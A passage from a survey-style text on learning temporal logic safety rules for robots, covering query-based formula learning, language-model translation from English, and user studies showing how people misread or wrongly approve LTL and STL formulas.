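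Recordings from both halls would reveal the problem. The trace ∅, {green}, {blue} would appear once as acceptable and once as unacceptable, and no formula over red, blue and green can give the same trace both labels. A learner that must fit all the data would report failure, which is a useful warning that a proposition may be missing. If only a few runs come from hall B, a learner that tolerates wrong labels could treat those runs as mislabeled and return "not blue U green" as before, without any warning.

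### Learning the propositions too

Recent robotics work such as *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) still takes the propositions and labelling function as given, but other work learns part of them.

Chou and colleagues' learner locates the boundaries of zones from demonstrated paths, and the designer needs to specify only the number of propositions and the form of their regions. With one spare proposition, such a learner might find the charger in hall B from the detours that drivers make to reach it.

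*Time to Reason* (2026) instead starts from a known formula and trains a neural network to recognize which images show which proposition. The network's only feedback is whether each sequence of images complies with the formula. If it misreads an image and so gets the verdict wrong, training corrects it.

This feedback may not determine what the propositions mean. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies "reasoning shortcuts", ways of renaming the propositions that still produce the right verdict on all the data. If the formula is "F green and F blue", a network that calls green zones blue and blue zones green gives the right verdict on every run. Some shortcuts remain even when the data include every possible run, because they come from a symmetry in the formula. If a designer reused this network to check "not blue U green", it would enforce "not green U blue"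 instead.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the propositions and the automaton together from raw observations and rewards. One network assigns each observation a probability for each symbol, and trainable tables hold the automaton's transitions and rewards. During training, a parameter can push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the result behave more like an ordinary automaton. They tested the method on navigation tasks in a small grid, with either coordinates or images as input. Agents that used the learned automaton generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent neural network as memory, and the difference was clearest on tasks with items to avoid.

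The method was given the correct number of symbols, five, an assumption Dewidar and Umili call unrealistic for many applications. High reward doesn't show that a learned symbol means what a person would call "green" or "charging", so someone still has to work out what each symbol stands for before using the automaton as a safety rule. No method can learn "charging" from recordings that contain no trace of the battery or the charger.

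## Getting the formula from people, and having people check it

If someone who knows the rule is available, a learning algorithm can query them about runs that its recordings don't include. That person can also write the missing part of a formula, or explain the rule in English for a language model to translate into temporal logic. Someone then has to check the formula, which is harder than many researchers have assumed.

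### Asking about runs on which formulas disagree

The learner that Roy and Huang present in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* needs only one skill from a person, which is telling acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with a few labelled runs.
2. List every formula up to a given size that agrees with all the labels, and take the smallest as the current hypothesis.
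3. Compare the hypothesis with another formula on the list by searching for a run on which they disagree.
4. If there is such a run, ask the person to label it. The label contradicts one of the two formulas. Remove every formula that it contradicts, and if the hypothesis is among them, continue with the other formula as the new hypothesis.
5. If there is no such run, the two formulas mean the same. Remove the other one without asking.
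6. Stop when the hypothesis is the only formula left.

The list comes from an enumerative search like the ones learners use on fixed data. To find a run that satisfies only one of two formulas, the program first tries short runs. It then rewrites both formulas step by step, as the robot's monitor does, until one would be true and the other false if the run ended there.

The robot's four original labelled runs left three smallest candidates: "not blue U green", X X blue and G F blue. Only the first is true on the one-step run {green}. Someone who knows the rule would accept this run, because the robot reached green without touching blue. X X blue is false on it because there is no third step, and G F blue is false because the run doesn't end in blue, so this one answer removes both accidental formulas.

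Roy and Huang's own example is a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user wants a delivery to follow every pickup, with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(not pickup U deliver)).

The user first accepts the run {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, where both events happen at the same step. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup. Later, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some step after each pickup but allows more pickups before that delivery. The learner compares this with the intended formula and shows the user the run {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The user rejects it, and the intended formula becomes the new hypothesis. The learner needed labels for 16 runs, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint about deliveries.

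### How many questions it takes

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas of two to seven symbols. For 20 of them, it could query any sequence of propositions (a "free trace"). The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments, including an office and a taxi service, and the learner could query only runs that were possible there. Each trial began with ten labelled runs.

The learner found a formula equivalent to the target in every trial, with up to 5.1 million formulas to consider. After the initial ten runs, it asked an average of 6.2 questions for free traces and 2.5 in the environments. For free traces, the average total rose from 10.6 labels for two-symbol targets to 20.9 for seven-symbol ones.

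A theorem explains the perfect score. The learner always ends with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is within the size limit and the search finds a distinguishing run whenever one exists. The size limit keeps the number of candidate formulas finite, and the number of questions after the initial runs is at most one less than the number of candidates with different meanings. This bound could be in the millions, but in practice one answer usually removes many formulas. If every answer halved the list, about 22 answers would reduce five million formulas to one.

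Two formulas count as equivalent in an environment if they agree on every run possible there. A taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and later deliver" are equivalent in the taxi world, and the learner may return either. The choice could matter if a designer reused the formula in another environment.

Comparing all the rivals takes time, so Roy and Huang also tried comparing the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stopping if none led to a question. Depending on the ranking, this version succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 trials on free traces and in 40 to 64 of 80 trials in the environments. It often failed because the three rivals were other ways of writing the hypothesis. Checking on 300 random runs exposed only 21 of the 135 wrong formulas from the environments. The rest disagreed with their targets on at most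 0.2 per cent of random runs. Those rare runs may be the ones that matter for a safety rule, so it is worth searching for disagreements deliberately.

One important limit of these results is that the teacher was a program that computed each label from the target formula and never made a mistake. The learner treats every label as correct, so a single wrong one permanently removes the true formula. If a person mislabels 2 per cent of runs, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is only about 72 per cent.

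The other limitation is that Roy and Huang set the maximum formula size one symbol above the size of the target, which a real user wouldn't know. When they raised the maximum by one more symbol for a seven-symbol target, the program generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The robot's full rule, G(not red) and (not blue U green), has six symbols and is small enough to find, but a rulebook of ten such bans is too large.

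### Hints

The learner can also ask whether a particular kind of thing is wrong, for example whether events happen in the wrong order or a task is left unfinished. If the answer is yes, it can ask for details, such as which events and in what order. These hints never change a label, but the learner can use them to decide which rival formulas to compare first or to search a smaller set of formulas first.

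Narrowing the search with correct hints about the kind of problem reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 on free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. It also cut the number of generated formulas by about a fifth. Detailed hints reduced the number of labels by a similar amount.

Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only to rank candidate formulas. But when the learner used them to narrow its search, success fell to between 54 and 74 per cent, because it widens the search only if no formula in the smaller set fits the labels. Some of these failures may be technicalities. In one, the learner returned F G a instead of G F a, and the two are equivalent on any finite trace with at least one step. Even so, ranking is the safer way to use a hint from someone who may be mistaken.

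### Adding a rule that the demonstrations lack

Someone who knows the missing rule and can write it in temporal logic doesn't need to answer questions about it. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) let an expert demonstrate a movement and then add requirements in LTL. In one example, a person pours from a cup by remote control. The demonstration may be shaky, so the person adds the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl". They also point out that a rule such as "move slowly near fragile objects" is easy to state but could take many demonstrations to convey.

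Their system trains a neural network to produce a movement from the positions of the robot and the objects. Training minimises

imitation loss + η × constraint loss.

The imitation loss measures how far the movement is from the demonstration, the constraint loss measures how badly it violates the formula, and η sets the balance between the two. For "always keep the speed at or below 0.015", speeds of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.012 give a constraint loss of 0.005, the largest amount by which any of them exceeds the limit. This loss resembles robustness with its sign reversed, except that it stops at zero, so driving more slowly than the limit requires doesn't reduce it further. The system uses smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum, and a loss of zero guarantees that the movement satisfies the formula only in the limit where these approximations become exact.

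A movement that satisfies the formula from one starting position may violate it from another. During training, a second procedure therefore searches near the recorded positions for starting positions from which the current movement violates the formula most severely, and the network trains on those. This makes violations less likely but can't rule them out. The formula also isn't a strict limit, because the weighting allows a closer imitation to offset a small violation.

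Innes and Ramamoorthy's expression for "until" scores the weak until, which can be satisfied even if the second condition never holds. The constraint loss for the pouring rule is therefore zero if the cup stays upright and never gets close to the bowl. The difference does little harm here because the demonstration still leads the cup to the bowl.

### Translating English with language models

Most people can't write such formulas, so one option is to have a language model translate their English. A fair test of the translation has to check whether it is true of the same runs as a correct formula. A score based on matching text would count "G(not red)" as a poor version of "not F red", although they mean the same thing. It could also rate "not green U blue" as close to "not blue U green", which uses the same symbols but states a different rule.

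Roy and Huang cite *Syntax is Easy, Semantics is Hard*, a 2026 evaluation of such translations by Danso, Hasan and colleagues. In their own work, they assume that a language model could translate users' hints, but they don't test this.

*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) reports that formulas from a language model tended to follow the English closely but lacked the necessary temporal operators. The researchers therefore used a program to turn each formula into a template, for example by adding an operator at the front, and search for a better formula of that form. They ran the program repeatedly until it produced formulas that scored well, so their results don't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

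Wording also varies between fields. *ADARULE* points out that translators usually depend on handwritten rules or templates that don't carry over to a new field. Datasets that pair sentences with formulas don't show which words correspond to which pattern, so ADARULE uses feedback to work out translation rules for each field.

In a talk called *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give an example of a sentence with two plausible translations: "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." If r means that the light is on, the candidates are

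r and F G(not r), and

not r U (r and X G(not r)).

The candidate that begins with r requires the light to be on at step 0, which is unnecessary according to the sentence. It also allows the light to be on at several steps. The until formula is correct for infinite traces, but on finite traces it wrongly rejects a run in which the light comes on only at the last step, because X requires a next step. A user who doesn't know LTL well would be unlikely to notice either mistake.

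### How people misread temporal logic

Several papers on learning formulas describe their results as "interpretable" in their titles, including those by Camacho and McIlraith, Kasenberg and Scheutz, and Roy and colleagues. Formulas are easier to inspect than a neural network, but experiments are needed to determine whether people understand them correctly.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began to study this after a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. They tested students on a logic course in three different years, and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. An initial round with 90 students produced a set of questions that revealed misunderstandings. In the three later rounds, the error rates were:

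| Group | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people get an ordinary formula wrong, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had caused trouble before. The kinds of mistake are more informative:

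- *A missing "always".* This was the most common error in writing. For the robot, "blue → X green" requires green after blue only if the robot starts in blue, whereas G(blue → X green) applies throughout the run.
- *Strong and weak until.* Many people thought that "x until y" doesn't require y ever to happen. When explaining formulas, half the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 made this mistake.
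- *An "until" that switches off.* Some people thought that x must become false once y holds. English encourages this. If a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, most listeners expect it to stop there, but the formula "on U destination" allows it to keep running.

Even specialists make mistakes with temporal logic formulas. Greenman and colleagues describe G(red) U (not red), a formula that students often wrote by mistake, as impossible to satisfy. But a run that starts with red off satisfies it immediately, because the right-hand side already holds.

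Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the study to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, and also asked people to judge whether a given run satisfies a given formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Logic | Judging a run | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
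| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics | LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows aren't comparable with each other. Within every row, judging a run was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. The researchers also gave wrong answers about one time in five when asked whether equations such as "not X a = X(not a)" hold on finite traces.

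This ordering supports Roy and Huang's decision to ask people only about runs. Their users would have an even simpler task in one respect, because they would compare a run with a rule they have in mind, without reading a formula. But they might be unsure about the rule, and these tests can't measure that.

### Checking whether a formula is safe

To approve a safety constraint, a person has to decide whether *every* run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

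The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who didn't move. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with an STL formula that limited blue's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the formula or some permitted plan would lose. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

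Average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the formulas in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Approving a formula that permits too much is the most dangerous error in a safety check, and learned formulas often have this fault.

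Siu and colleagues presented the formulas as symbols, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the formula, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

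Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on people other than the authors.

Participants in the experiment had to work out the consequences of a longer formula in an unfamiliar game, and most had no training, so people may still be able to understand a short rule such as G(not red). But a designer who approves a robot's constraint faces the same kind of task, usually in a more complicated world. The results are good evidence that writing a constraint as a formula isn't enough to make a person's approval of it reliable.

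### Attempts to help

Having people work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 people in a similar game. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied a formula before calling it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked that the runs satisfied the formula. A control group answered without drawing runs.

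| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With only about 15 people per group after exclusions, the study could easily have missed an improvement of several points. The scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent, because there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

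When a formula was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. A formula is safe only if it makes losing impossible, and drawing three winning runs shows only that winning is possible. One participant reported a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such cases, for example by showing people runs that only just satisfy the formula.

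PICK, a tool by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, chooses the examples for the user. A language model translates the user's description into several candidate formulas. PICK then finds runs that some candidates accept and others reject, and has the user classify them, much as Roy and Huang's learner does. For the sentence about the red light, it could show a run on which the light is off, then on once, then off again. The until formula accepts this run and the other candidate rejects it. If the user's answers rule out every candidate, PICK reports that none fits.

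Prasad and colleagues report that PICK works significantly better than showing users the formulas. In a study of people with almost no knowledge of LTL, the candidate formulas were answers people had given in the earlier research on misreadings. The median participant classified 13 runs when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 8 when there were three. That is manageable for one rule, but a long rulebook would need many such sessions. PICK can only choose among the formulas it has, so if they all share a mistake, the user has to notice it in the runs.

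*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often label examples wrongly and that labels may fail to capture what people want. Its system instead clarifies what a program should do by asking the user to choose one of a few descriptions of possible behaviour. For the robot, it might ask whether an idle robot breaks the rule about blue. That one question would settle the choice between strong and weak until.

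Another approach is to train people. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor built from the catalogue of common mistakes. The tutor creates wrong answers that each match a particular misunderstanding. If a student picks one, it explains the error with an example run and asks more questions on the same point. Better names may help too. Students misread the operator X in a version of LTL that called it "after". Greenman and colleagues found signs of improvement when the course renamed it "next_state".

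### The wording of a rule and its purpose

A person can understand a formula perfectly and still approve it when it doesn't achieve its purpose. In hall A, where the ramps are steep and blue and the chargers are in the green zones, "not blue U green" is meant to make the robot recharge before it climbs. A robot that enters a green zone for one step and drives on satisfies the formula, even with an almost empty battery. The formula also requires a robot that has not yet been to green to stay out of blue, even if someone is lying injured on the ramp.

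A designer can fix the formula for both cases by replacing "green" with "battery above 80 per cent" and adding an exception for emergencies, but has to think of the cases first. Asking people about runs helps only if they see enough of each run to judge it. The trace {green}, {blue} doesn't show how long the robot charged, so a person who sees only the trace may accept a run that someone watching a full recording might reject.

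Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its purpose. They use example scenarios to show why an agent may need an explicit account of that purpose, and why data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning can't provide it on their own. They propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. The robot would have to work out that it visits green to charge, so a brief touch of the zone doesn't count and an emergency on the ramp might justify breaking the rule.
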